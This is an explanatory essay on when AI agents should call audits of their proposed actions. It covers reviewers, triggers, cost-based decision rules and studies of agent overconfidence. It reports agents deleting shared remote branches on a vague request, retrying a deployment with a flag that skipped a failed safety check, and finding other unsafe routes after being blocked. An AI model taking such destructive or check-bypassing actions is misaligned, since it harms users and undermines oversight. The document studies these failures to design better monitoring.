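# When an AI agent should call a check on its own reasoning before acting

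## What a reasoning audit is and who can call it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools to take actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. A reasoning audit is a review of the agent's reasoning or proposed action before that action takes effect. Auditing every step makes an agent slow and expensive, but without any audits its mistakes take effect unchecked. The agent's builder therefore also needs a trigger, which is a rule or judgement that determines whether an audit runs at a given step.

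Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases adapted from that log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in git, the program most software teams use to track changes to their code. Local branches are on a developer's own machine, while remote branches are on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match against them, and issued a delete command. Anthropic wants such a command blocked because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

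Anthropic classes the incident as overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving. Several things might have made this agent stop and check: its own doubt about which branches the user meant, a standing rule about deletions on a shared server, a second program that read the command first, or a person who happened to be watching. These triggers fail in different circumstances.

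### Where an audit fits in the agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and other agents follow much the same cycle. The model receives the user's request as text and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the command, appends the output to the text, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. One message from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

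The model itself therefore never deletes anything. It requests a tool call, the harness runs it, and an audit can take place in between. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes hooks, pieces of code that can intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. If the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal in place of the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, sorts checks by whether they happen before execution, at run time or afterwards. In the branch case, the listing was harmless, but the delete command needed a check after the agent wrote it and before the harness ran it, because a later check could only have reported the loss.

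An audit can also be a tool that the model calls. The model requests an audit as it would request a file, receives the verdict as text, and may disregard it. *VReAct* (2026), a proposal for building verification into agents, would not call this verification. It requires, among other things, that the verdict come from a component distinct from the one that produced the work, and that the controlling software enforce it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) uses a different criterion, for agents that check work they have already produced. It counts a check only if the agent obtains outside evidence, for instance by running a test or querying a service, so a remark that the result "looks correct" does not qualify.

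### Who reviews

The simplest reviewer is the same model, given a checklist and asked to look again. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *No Action Without a NOD*, used this kind of self-review as a baseline in tests of six open-weight models on simulated customer-service tasks. Self-review lowered the success rate of five of the six models on retail tasks but raised it for all six on airline tasks. Yang and colleagues call self-repair "often unreliable or highly condition-dependent", and their results better support the second description.

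A fresh copy of the model, or another model of similar strength, starts without the agent's conversation in its context. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends this for code review, on the ground that a reviewer with fresh context is "less biased" and free of the main agent's influence. The evidence is mixed. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a separate critic either the task and the agent's changes, or those together with a record of the agent's steps. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, critics with the record raised average accuracy across seven models by 8.4 and 9.5 percentage points in two variants, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 for critics without it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix, neither arrangement was clearly better, and on visual tasks the critics did better without the record. An agent's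 own account may sway a reviewer, but it also gives the reviewer claims to test. These critics reviewed whole pieces of work before acceptance, so the results may not apply to an audit of a single command.

A stronger model can review a weaker one. In Yang and colleagues' main design, small models hold the conversation and propose actions. GPT-5.1, which is more expensive, reviews only the actions that could do damage and returns one of three verdicts: pass, revise or abort.

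Any of these models can also be instructed to find faults. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) describes an adversarial audit in which the auditor receives the agent's reasoning, its stated assumptions, the facts it has verified, and evidence such as retrieved documents or tool outputs. The auditor records each step that this material does not support in a fixed format for repair. It offers no answer of its own, so the audit does not become a vote between two guesses. *RAudit* (2026) adds a stopping rule. Its auditor scores the written reasoning and checks whether the conclusion matches it. The auditor passes reasoning that scores above a threshold and shows no known fault, and returns the rest with a targeted critique. If the reasoning does not pass within the allowed rounds, the system declines to answer and specifies which evidence is missing. That design addresses mathematical and causal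 questions, where declining to answer does little harm, whereas an agent halfway through a deployment has fewer good places to stop.

The last kind of reviewer is a deterministic program, which gives the same verdict every time. The in-car assistant in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) has 25 coded gates. One blocks any call containing an identifier that no earlier tool result has returned, so the assistant can navigate only to a location it has looked up. Another catches the assistant saying it cannot check the rear window when it never tried to read the window's position. A language model judges only the findings that the gates mark as uncertain, and it cannot overturn a certain one. Gates like these are fast, but they test only the conditions someone has coded. The identifier gate would have allowed the branch deletion, since the agent had listed the branches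 and every name it deleted presumably came from that list. It would also have allowed the action in another of Anthropic's cases, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which was a real job but may have belonged to somebody else.

Developers can already add small audit tools to an existing agent. Irrational, an open-source project, offers one through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Irrational's *Wire the bias engine into your agent* explains that the tool runs no model. An agent submits a decision and its reasoning for it, and the tool returns a catalogue of 22 biases and a procedure for an adversarial review, which the agent's own model carries out. Irrational's *An engine for telling you no* summarises the fixed instruction, which is to assume bias, refuse to validate and argue the other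 side. This is essentially same-model review with a well-written checklist, although Irrational also suggests having a second agent run it on the first one's work.

Such tools are mostly untested. Irrational cites general research on debiasing but no trial of the tool itself. Vibe Check MCP is a similar tool in which another model questions the agent's plan. Across 153 runs, success rose from about 27% to 54% and harmful actions fell from about 83% to 42%, but these figures come from the developer's own study and deserve caution.

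### Who decides that an audit runs

The reviewer and the trigger are separate choices. A very good reviewer is no use at a step where nothing calls it.

The simplest arrangement lets the agent decide when to call an audit. Vibe Check MCP uses this arrangement. According to its documentation, developers should instruct the agent to call the tool after planning and before major actions. The wording makes the call mandatory, but the agent still judges which actions are major. The advisor tool, a deployed product, also lets the agent decide when to call it.

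With a fixed rule in the harness, the agent no longer makes that judgement. Yang and colleagues send every tool call that changes the outside world to the reviewer and exempt calls that only read. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents that load packaged instructions (skills). By default, every irreversible call stops for a human, while reversible calls run through a transaction buffer. The rule is relaxed only for what prior verification of a skill covered. Either rule would have caught the branch deletion, whatever the agent believed about it.

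A separate classifier, a model that sorts actions into kinds, is a middle option. It can assess the specific command, which a fixed rule mostly cannot, and it has no stake in the agent's plan. Anthropic's auto mode uses a fast classifier to choose which actions get a slower check that uses reasoning.

A person can also call for an audit, for example by running Claude Code's built-in code review command. This differs from the permission prompts that Claude Code shows by default before it runs commands or modifies files, because a rule triggers those prompts and the person does the reviewing.

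### What a trigger can look at

Whoever decides when to audit needs a basis for the decision. The obvious one is the agent's confidence, with an audit whenever the agent is unsure. Others are the stakes and reversibility, which are separate because the seriousness of a mistake doesn't determine whether it can be undone. Audits can also be tied to stages of the task, such as after planning, after each edit, or when the agent announces that it has finished. They can follow signs of difficulty, such as repeated errors or failed tests. In another of Anthropic's cases, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with a flag that skipped the check, which is a very clear sign. Finally, audits can be random, covering, say, one action in twenty.

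The branch deletion distinguishes these triggers fairly well. Stakes and reversibility were both grounds for an audit. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the agent hesitated or ran into errors, so a trigger based on confidence or signs of difficulty would probably not have fired. A trigger at the end of the task would have fired too late. Random sampling at one in twenty would have had only a 5% chance of catching the deletion, but it is useful for measuring how often the agent errs on actions that looked safe by every other measure.

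### The terms for measuring a trigger

Coverage is the share of wrong actions that are audited before they take effect. If an agent takes 20 wrong actions in a week and audits run before 15 of them, coverage is 75%. The detection rate is the probability that an audit catches an error that is present. At a detection rate of 60%, those 15 audits stop 9 errors. The share of all errors stopped is coverage times the detection rate, which here is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, or 45%.

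Stopping an error doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents on transactional tasks in which a check blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication.

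Friction is the time, money, interruptions and false alarms that audits add. Claude Code's permission prompts are an example. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of them, but also that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention, so the 93% doesn't show how many of the actions were harmless. For a check that blocks actions, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, so blocking 10 out of 200 harmless actions gives 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, so missing 6 out of 15 harmful actions gives 40%.

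Under-calling means skipping an audit that would have been worth doing, as the agent did with the branches. Zhang and colleagues found that coding agents followed only 6.2–13.6% of their editing turns with a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. Some of the unchecked edits surely needed no immediate check, so the figure does not measure under-calling directly. Reminders to check raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 3.5 to 5.4 points, which suggests that some of the skipped checks mattered.

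Over-calling is the reverse, running an audit whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent instructed to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This removed a component the task required, and the run failed even though the agent tried to rebuild what it had deleted. Without the instructions, the same model passed.

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties of an agent's confidence, and an agent can have one without the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual rates of success. An agent that reports 80% confidence on a hundred tasks and completes 80 of them is well calibrated. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Researchers measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure,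 with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If an agent reports 90% on every task and succeeds on 90% of them, it has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence is useless as a trigger for an audit. Another agent might report 99% on every success and 97% on every failure. It is badly calibrated, but auditing whenever its confidence falls below 98% would catch every failure and no successes. Discrimination therefore matters more for deciding when to audit, provided that someone can find the right threshold.

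### The central difficulty

An agent that uses its own confidence to decide whether to run an audit relies on the judgement the audit is meant to test. If the agent in the branch case took "old branches" to include the remote ones, the same misreading made the deletion look correct and a check look unnecessary. Yang and colleagues ask whether the agent "is already operating on an incorrect task state" (a wrong picture of its task), which uncertainty at the current step may not reveal.

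Confidence can still be a useful trigger if it separates errors from correct answers better than chance, and an agent may well be less sure, on average, when it is wrong. But the trigger misses errors the agent is confident about, and a better reviewer cannot catch them because it never sees them. Suppose an agent runs an audit whenever its confidence falls below 70%, and 12 of its 20 errors come at 70% or higher. Coverage is then 40%, and even a perfect reviewer would miss those 12 errors.

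## The decision theory of checking before acting

An audit is worth running when it prevents more loss, on average, than it causes. A trigger can apply this rule to each action, but the result depends heavily on the probability that the action is wrong, which the agent usually has to estimate itself.

### When an audit pays

Let e be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong action takes effect. An agent that acts without an audit loses e·L on average.

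An audit costs c every time it runs. If the action is wrong, the audit catches it with probability d (the detection rate) and prevents the loss. With probability 1 − d it misses the error and the loss occurs anyway. If the action is right, the audit raises a false alarm with probability f, and each false alarm costs F, for instance in delay while somebody sorts it out. The average cost of acting with an audit is therefore:

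c + e·(1 − d)·L + (1 − e)·f·F

The audit pays when this comes to less than e·L. Subtracting e·(1 − d)·L from both sides leaves the rule:

e·d·L > c + (1 − e)·f·F

The left side is the loss the audit prevents on average, and the right side is the audit's cost in money. Solving for e shows that the audit is worth running once e exceeds (c + f·F) / (d·L + f·F).

Suppose an audit costs $0.50, catches 60% of errors, and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions, with each false alarm costing $5. The audit is then worth running when the probability of an error exceeds 0.75 / (0.6·L + 0.25), where L is the loss in dollars from an uncaught error.

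| Loss from a wrong action | Audit pays once the error probability exceeds | Equivalent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 88% | below 12% |
| $5 | 23% | below 77% |
| $10 | 12% | below 88% |
| $50 | 2.5% | below 97.5% |
| $1,000 | 0.12% | below 99.88% |

When a mistake costs less than about $0.83, this audit never pays, even if the action is certain to be wrong. At L = $5, a reviewer that catches only 30% of errors raises the threshold from 23% to 43%, and one that wrongly flags 20% of harmless actions raises it to 37.5%.

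Suppose an agent is 92% sure of an action with $5 at stake. It estimates e at 8%, so the audit would prevent $0.24 of loss and cost $0.73. The agent correctly applies the rule and skips the audit. But if such actions succeed only 35% of the time, e is 65%, and the audit would prevent $1.95 of loss at a cost of about $0.59. The agent then loses about $1.36 on average with each skipped audit because its estimate of e was wrong.

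The same mistake is harmless at L = $1,000, because an agent that is 92% sure should call the audit anyway. High stakes therefore protect against moderate overconfidence, but not against certainty. If an agent sets e to zero, the left side of the rule is zero however large the loss is, so the rule never triggers an audit.

The rule also makes simplifications that mostly overstate the audit's value. It assumes that a caught error does no further harm, but the agents in the study that Dantas and colleagues describe found other unsafe routes after a check blocked them. It also treats d as constant, but a reviewer that is a copy of the agent may well share the misreading behind a confident error, so d is probably lowest for the errors that matter most here.

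### A check has to be able to change the action

The rule assumes that a bad verdict stops the action. If the agent would go ahead whatever the reviewer said, the audit costs $0.50 and prevents nothing. Decision theorists study this as the value of information. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard and applies it to agents that carry stored facts between sessions and must decide which to recheck.

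The value of a check comes entirely from the results that would lead the agent to do something else. Wang and colleagues prove that if a check is instead scored by how much it lowers the expected loss of the planned action, the score can never be positive, so a planner that used it would never check anything. For example, an action with an 8% chance of losing $5 has an expected loss of $0.40. A check will raise that figure if it finds trouble and lower it if it doesn't, but the average over the possible results is still $0.40.

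Their main example is a shipping address that a user supplied sixty days ago, stored with a confidence of 0.72. If the agent is about to send printed documents, checking the address is more trouble than an occasional misdelivery. If it is about to send something valuable, it should confirm the address first and decline to send the item if it can't. The stored address is the same in both cases, so no score computed from the memory alone can give the right answer in both.

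The simple rule leaves out the option of declining, which puts an upper limit on the stakes at which an imperfect check is useful. Suppose the address has a 28% chance of being wrong, a check costs $0.50 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining to ship costs $10. On Wang and colleagues' formulas, the agent should ship without checking if a misdelivery would cost less than about $15, check first if it would cost between $15 and about $224, and decline without checking above that. For example, if a misdelivery costs $300, the 4% chance of error that remains after a check confirms the address is an expected loss of about $12, which is more than the cost of declining. The agent would decline whatever the check found, so the check is worthless. For a coding agent, "decline" would often mean asking the user.

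Wang and colleagues built a gate of this kind and tested whether it responds to stakes. They held the action and the evidence fixed and changed only the size of the loss, with 500 cases at each level. The gate checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. At the high level, it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the loss let through 64.2%.

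A second test, on simulated app tasks, shows how much checking every action reduces task success. With no checks, agents completed 35.5% of tasks, and harmful actions ran in 19.0% of the cases that the gate could assess. Checking before every action cut the harmful share to 6.3% but also cut task success to 11.0%. The gate achieved a much better tradeoff, with a harmful share of 7.9% and task success of 28.0%. However, these losses come from simulators, and someone has to set L by hand where no such signal exists.

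### Rejecting and deferring

The audit rule is related to C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters and could reject an unclear one instead of guessing. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its best guess has a probability above 1 − c of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that when c is 0.2, the machine should answer whenever it is more than 80% sure, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

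Chow's rule is the audit rule with a perfect reviewer (d = 1 and f = 0), in which case the audit is worthwhile once e exceeds c/L. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version in which the cost of rejection varies from case to case, and agents need something similar because their stakes vary. The point about 88% and 96% also applies here, since an agent's estimate of its chance of success only has to fall on the right side of the threshold. At $5, an agent that claims a 92% chance of success but succeeds 80% of the time still makes the right decision.

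Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were very inaccurate. Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. The builder of an agent could likewise set separate thresholds for different kinds of action, for example if the agent is more overconfident about deletions than about edits.

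Selective prediction is the wider study of models that answer some cases and abstain on the rest. Researchers plot a model's accuracy on the cases it answers against the share it answers. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real models with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a model is right on 80% of cases, the ideal ranking would let it answer that 80% without error. If it answered 90% of cases, its accuracy would drop to about 89%, because the extra 10% would all be wrong. Real models are less accurate than the ideal when answering the same share of cases, partly because they rank some of their errors above some of their correct answers.

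In selective prediction, the process ends when the model abstains. In learning to defer, the case then goes to another decision-maker, usually a human expert, and the aim is to find the best division of labour between model and expert. Which cases to hand over therefore depends on the expert's chance of being right as well as the model's. Similarly, whether to call an audit depends on how likely the audit is to be right, as well as on the agent's doubt. When the agent in Anthropic's log had to work out which job "cancel my job" referred to, a second copy of the model might have made the same guess, but a program that looked up who owned the job would have settled the question.

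### When to trust a cheap check

A builder often has two reviewers available, an unreliable one that uses few resources and a trustworthy one that uses more. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when the first is enough, treating the problem as a case of learning to defer.

In their setup, a language model produces a response, which may be a whole answer or a single step. A weak verifier gives it a score w between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the response is more likely to be correct. A strong verifier, such as a human inspector or an executed test, gives a verdict of right or wrong that the analysis treats as the truth. A policy uses the weak score to decide whether to accept the response, reject it, or send it to the strong verifier and follow the verdict.

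Kiyani and colleagues judge a policy by how often it accepts wrong responses, how often it rejects right ones, and how often it calls the strong verifier. For a check on actions, the first two are the false-negative and false-positive rates.

Suppose the weak score w is calibrated, so that it equals the probability that the response is right. Let the loss be 1 for running a strong check, a for accepting a wrong response, and b for rejecting a right one. Accepting a response then has an expected loss of a·(1 − w), and rejecting it has an expected loss of b·w. The best policy chooses the option with the smallest expected loss, so it rejects when w is below 1/b, accepts when w is above 1 − 1/a, and calls the strong verifier in between. For example, if a = 10 and b = 4, it rejects below 0.25 and accepts above 0.9. When a and b are both small, the middle range disappears and the strong check is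 never worth running.

Calibration alone doesn't make a weak verifier useful, since one that gives every response the same score can still be perfectly calibrated. It also needs what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, meaning that its scores often fall near 0 or 1. When a weak verifier is both calibrated and sharp, the policy can settle most cases with that verifier alone.

In practice nobody can assume calibration, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that adjusts the two thresholds as it runs. The operator sets a target for each error rate. The algorithm always sends cases that score between the thresholds to the strong verifier, along with a small random share of the rest.

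The accept threshold moves whenever the strong verifier finds a response wrong. It rises if the response scored above the threshold, where the policy would normally accept it, and falls slightly if the response scored below. With a target of 5%, the upward step is 19 times as large as the downward one, so the two balance when 5% of wrong responses score above the threshold. The algorithm also gives extra weight to results from the random checks. If it checks only one in ten of the responses it would otherwise accept, each result counts ten times, because it also represents nine unchecked responses. The reject threshold works in the same way on right responses.

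The policy guarantees, with high probability, that both error rates stay below their targets plus a margin. This holds for any sequence of questions, any language model and any weak verifier, however bad. The margin shrinks as the number of cases grows and widens as random checks become rarer. With a random-check rate of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong responses and about 3 points after 100,000. The guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. An agent could meet a 5% target even if most of the errors it let through were deletions, because the policy uses only the weak score and does not account for the stakes.

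The experiments converged faster than the guarantee requires. Kiyani and colleagues used school competition mathematics problems at three difficulty levels and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions and DeepSeek-Chat gave the weak scores. With targets of 5%, the final error rates on the mathematics problems were between 4.3% and 5.3%.

On Sudoku, calling the strong verifier on every move gave 44.2% accuracy with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle, while the weak verifier alone gave 33.6%. Selective Strong Verification with targets of 1% reached 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer than checking every move, and lost about one point of accuracy. With targets of 10%, it reached 39.0% with 1.24 strong checks. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where a builder would most like to rely on the weak verifier. There, 2 strong checks per problem gave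 60% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks. The weak verifier's scores were also worse on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.88 on the easiest ones.

The strong verifier used the answer key that came with each task. An agent about to delete a branch has no such key, and its most reliable reviewer, probably the user, can also be wrong. The two-stage design is already in use, for example in Anthropic's auto mode.

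### Only when "epistemically necessary"

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) would have agents call outside help much less often. In *Position*, they argue that an agent should use external tools only when "epistemically necessary", meaning that it cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. They call their framework the Theory of Agent.

The framework divides tasks into those a given model can complete reliably by internal reasoning and those that need outside help. The line between them, the model's knowledge boundary, differs from model to model. The agent estimates its chance of succeeding unaided and calls a tool if the estimate falls below some threshold. In the main example, two agents are asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. One looks up each man, and the other answers from memory. Both answer correctly, but Wang, Qian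 and colleagues consider the lookups a fault.

The argument concerns waste and, more interestingly, learning. Wang, Qian and colleagues hold that every task requires a minimum of "epistemic effort", which an agent can shift between reasoning and tools but cannot avoid. If training rewards only correct answers, the agent can earn the reward by relying on a reliable tool. It then gets little practice at working things out, and its reasoning stops improving on tasks it could have learned to do alone.

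Reflection counts as an internal tool in this framework, so an agent would be free to reread its own plan. A test run or a stronger model counts as an external tool. On a strict reading, the agent should call an external tool only when it could not reliably get the action right by itself.

This principle presupposes accurate self-knowledge. An agent that wrongly believes a task lies within its boundary will see no need for help, so if it follows the principle it will carry on. Wang, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can only estimate its boundary, which they call latent, and that an agent that overestimates itself will hallucinate or reason incorrectly. They propose training agents to judge themselves better. That makes the principle a sensible goal for training, but a risky rule for agents whose self-assessment nobody has tested.

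Related work gives the reply some support. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares models with no tools and models that always use them, to find where tools help. The models' own judgments of when they needed a tool matched these results only in part, and GPT-5.5 sometimes called a tool after reporting that it needed none. The comparison also showed that unneeded calls can hurt performance, which favours Wang, Qian and colleagues. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) likewise determines need from what a model can do rather than from what it reports. According to *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), work on matching tool use to the knowledge boundary has concentrated on overuse and has rarely tested self-awareness.

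The learning argument may apply only partly to audits. It concerns training, and a deployed model whose weights no longer change loses no skill by having its work reviewed. An audit also comes after the agent has done its own reasoning, so it replaces less of that reasoning than a lookup does. The argument still applies to an agent trained with a reviewer always present, since that agent might learn to be careless.

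The costs are also unequal. In the worked example, an unneeded audit wastes at most $0.75 on average, while skipping a needed one can lose all of L. A threshold that accounted for L would answer most of this objection. Wang, Qian and colleagues allow thresholds to vary with risk tolerance, but they justify their rule by how it allocates effort, and explicitly not by cost.

### Poor calibration and poor discrimination

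An agent can misjudge its own reliability in two ways, and only one is easy to correct. The easy case is an agent that is overconfident but consistent. Suppose it is right 90% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, 70% of the time when it reports 95%, and 35% of the time when it reports 92%. With $5 at stake, an audit is worth its cost when the true chance of success is below 77%. A trigger that calls for an audit when reported confidence is below 77% would never fire, because the agent never reports less than 92%. A trigger set at 97% would fire on reports of 95% and 92% but not 99%, so it would call for an audit only when one is worthwhile. To find the new threshold, the builder needs only a record of past reports and outcomes.

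*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reports a repair of this kind on a set of questions about obscure facts. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy was about 62 percentage points. Fitting a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, constrained so that higher confidence never maps to lower accuracy, reduced the gap to about 3 points.

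They also tested whether models can follow a checking rule when given the right probabilities. In their test problem, one of several boxes holds a prize. The agent can commit to a box or open boxes to look first, but each look shrinks the prize. If each look reduces the prize to 90% of its value, the agent should commit once it is more than 90% sure of a box, and otherwise open the likeliest one. Even a small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the best policy when given the probabilities. For simple problems like this one, then, estimating the probabilities is much harder than using them.

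No recalibration curve can help an agent that reports 92% on everything, because any threshold audits either all of its actions or none. More generally, a curve that never reverses the order of two reports leaves the agent's least confident actions at the bottom of the list. Rabanser and Papernot prove that such recalibration doesn't change which cases are accepted at a given acceptance rate. In their tests on image classification, a standard recalibration method improved calibration but hardly improved the choice of cases to accept. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does change the order, helped most. Their main experiments used synthetic data and images, so how much agents would benefit is an open question, but the argument about order holds for any confidence score.

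In the limiting case, the agent's confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 200 are wrong, and the budget allows 100 audits. If its confidence is distributed the same way over right and wrong actions, its 100 least confident actions will include about 20 wrong ones, as will 100 actions drawn at random, so coverage is about 10% either way. Strictly, an AUROC of 0.5 guarantees this only on average across thresholds, and a trigger could beat random audits at one threshold if it did worse at another. Rabanser and Papernot make the related point that a higher AUROC does not always mean better accuracy on the accepted cases.

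Even if an agent's confidence is uninformative, the harness can still use the stakes to decide which actions to audit. If every action has the same 20% chance of being wrong, the audit rule depends only on L. With the earlier costs, the harness should audit all actions that could lose more than about $5.83, and only those.

### Why some audits should be random

A confidence trigger checks only the actions an agent doubts, so it produces no evidence about the rest. If the agent is often wrong when it is sure, those errors will not appear in the audit log. Kiyani and colleagues therefore include random strong checks in their algorithm. Without them, the policy could drift into accepting nearly everything, with no evidence that its error rate had passed the target.

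Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week with $10 at stake in each, and reports 92% confidence in all of them. The threshold at $10 is 88%, so the agent never calls an audit. The harness now audits a random 5% of these actions, or 50 a week. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, the sample will contain about 10 wrong actions. The reviewer catches 6 and raises 2 false alarms on the other 40, so it flags 8 out of 50, or 16%. Correcting for the reviewer's errors gives (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20, which is the true error rate.

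These audits stop only 6 of the week's 200 errors. Their main value is that their results can change the policy. If the error rate is 20%, auditing every one of these actions would save about $0.50 per action after costs, or $500 a week. If the agent had been right that its error rate was 8%, the random audits would have lost only about $12.50 a week, after counting the errors they stopped. One week's sample gives a rough estimate of the error rate, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Four weeks of samples reduce that to about 5.

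The harness has to draw the sample, since an agent that chose its own "random" actions might skip the ones it considered obviously safe. The reviewer should also be as strong as the budget allows, because one that shares the agent's misreadings will miss the same errors and make the agent look better than it is.

Random audits are poor at finding errors that are rare and very expensive. At L = $1,000, an audit pays for itself if at least about one action in 800 is wrong. With a detection rate of 60%, catching one error at that rate would take roughly 1,300 random audits, which would also raise about 65 false alarms. At a sampling rate of 5%, the agent would by then have taken 26,000 such actions, including about 32 errors, nearly all of which would have taken effect.

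## Experiments on whether agents can predict their own failures

A trigger based on confidence works only if the agent reports lower confidence when it is likely to fail. Researchers have tested this by asking agents to estimate their probability of success and comparing the estimates with the results. Most agents overestimated their chances. If the overconfidence is consistent, a builder can correct for it by adjusting the threshold. It is less clear whether agents report lower confidence when they fail than when they succeed, and the results vary with the model, the task and when the agent gives its estimate.

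### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the probability of success. This agent could read and search the code but not change it. Because the model was the same, differences between its estimates reflect the information and instructions it received.

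The second agent gave estimates before the work began, when 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps were complete, and after the work was finished. For the final estimate, it saw the patch (the proposed code changes). In another version of this final review, Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs |
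|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Agents' estimates of their chance of success, made after finishing the work, exceeded their actual success rates by 34 to 55 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting averaged 99%, so they differed little from task to task.

The AUROC values, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues give them, show how well the estimates ranked successes above failures:

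| Model | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The intervals are wide because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. Only the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 looking for bugs lies entirely above 0.5. For the others, the data are compatible with confidence that is either no better than chance or moderately useful.

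All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than in the standard review afterwards, even though they had less information. The individual differences are not statistically significant, so this may be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one task, which was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the advance estimate of the chance of success was 45%, mainly because the agent didn't know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing the patch, the reviewing agent raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. A rule that triggers an audit below 70% would have triggered one on the first estimate but not on the second.

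As the agents worked, their confidence fell on successful and failing tasks alike, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure. Between the first and last mid-task checkpoints, average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. The averages for successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other throughout, and Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly further on tasks it went on to complete. By the last checkpoint, a 70% threshold would probably have sent most of Claude Opus 4.5's work for audit, whether or not it was sound. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the checkpoints.

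### What a 70% threshold would miss

Suppose a harness audits work whenever the estimated chance of success is below 70%, and its audits detect 60% of the failures they examine. Across all the models and methods that Kaddour and colleagues tested, 62% of the estimates on failing tasks were 70% or higher. At that rate, the harness would audit 38% of failures and catch about 23% of all failures (0.38 × 0.60).

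| Source of the estimate | Failures rated 70% or higher | Coverage | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods together | 62% | 38% | 23% |
| Standard review | 72% | 28% | 17% |
| Fault-finding review | 45% | 55% | 33% |

Auditing everything would catch 60%. With estimates from standard review, even a perfect reviewer would miss 72% of failures.
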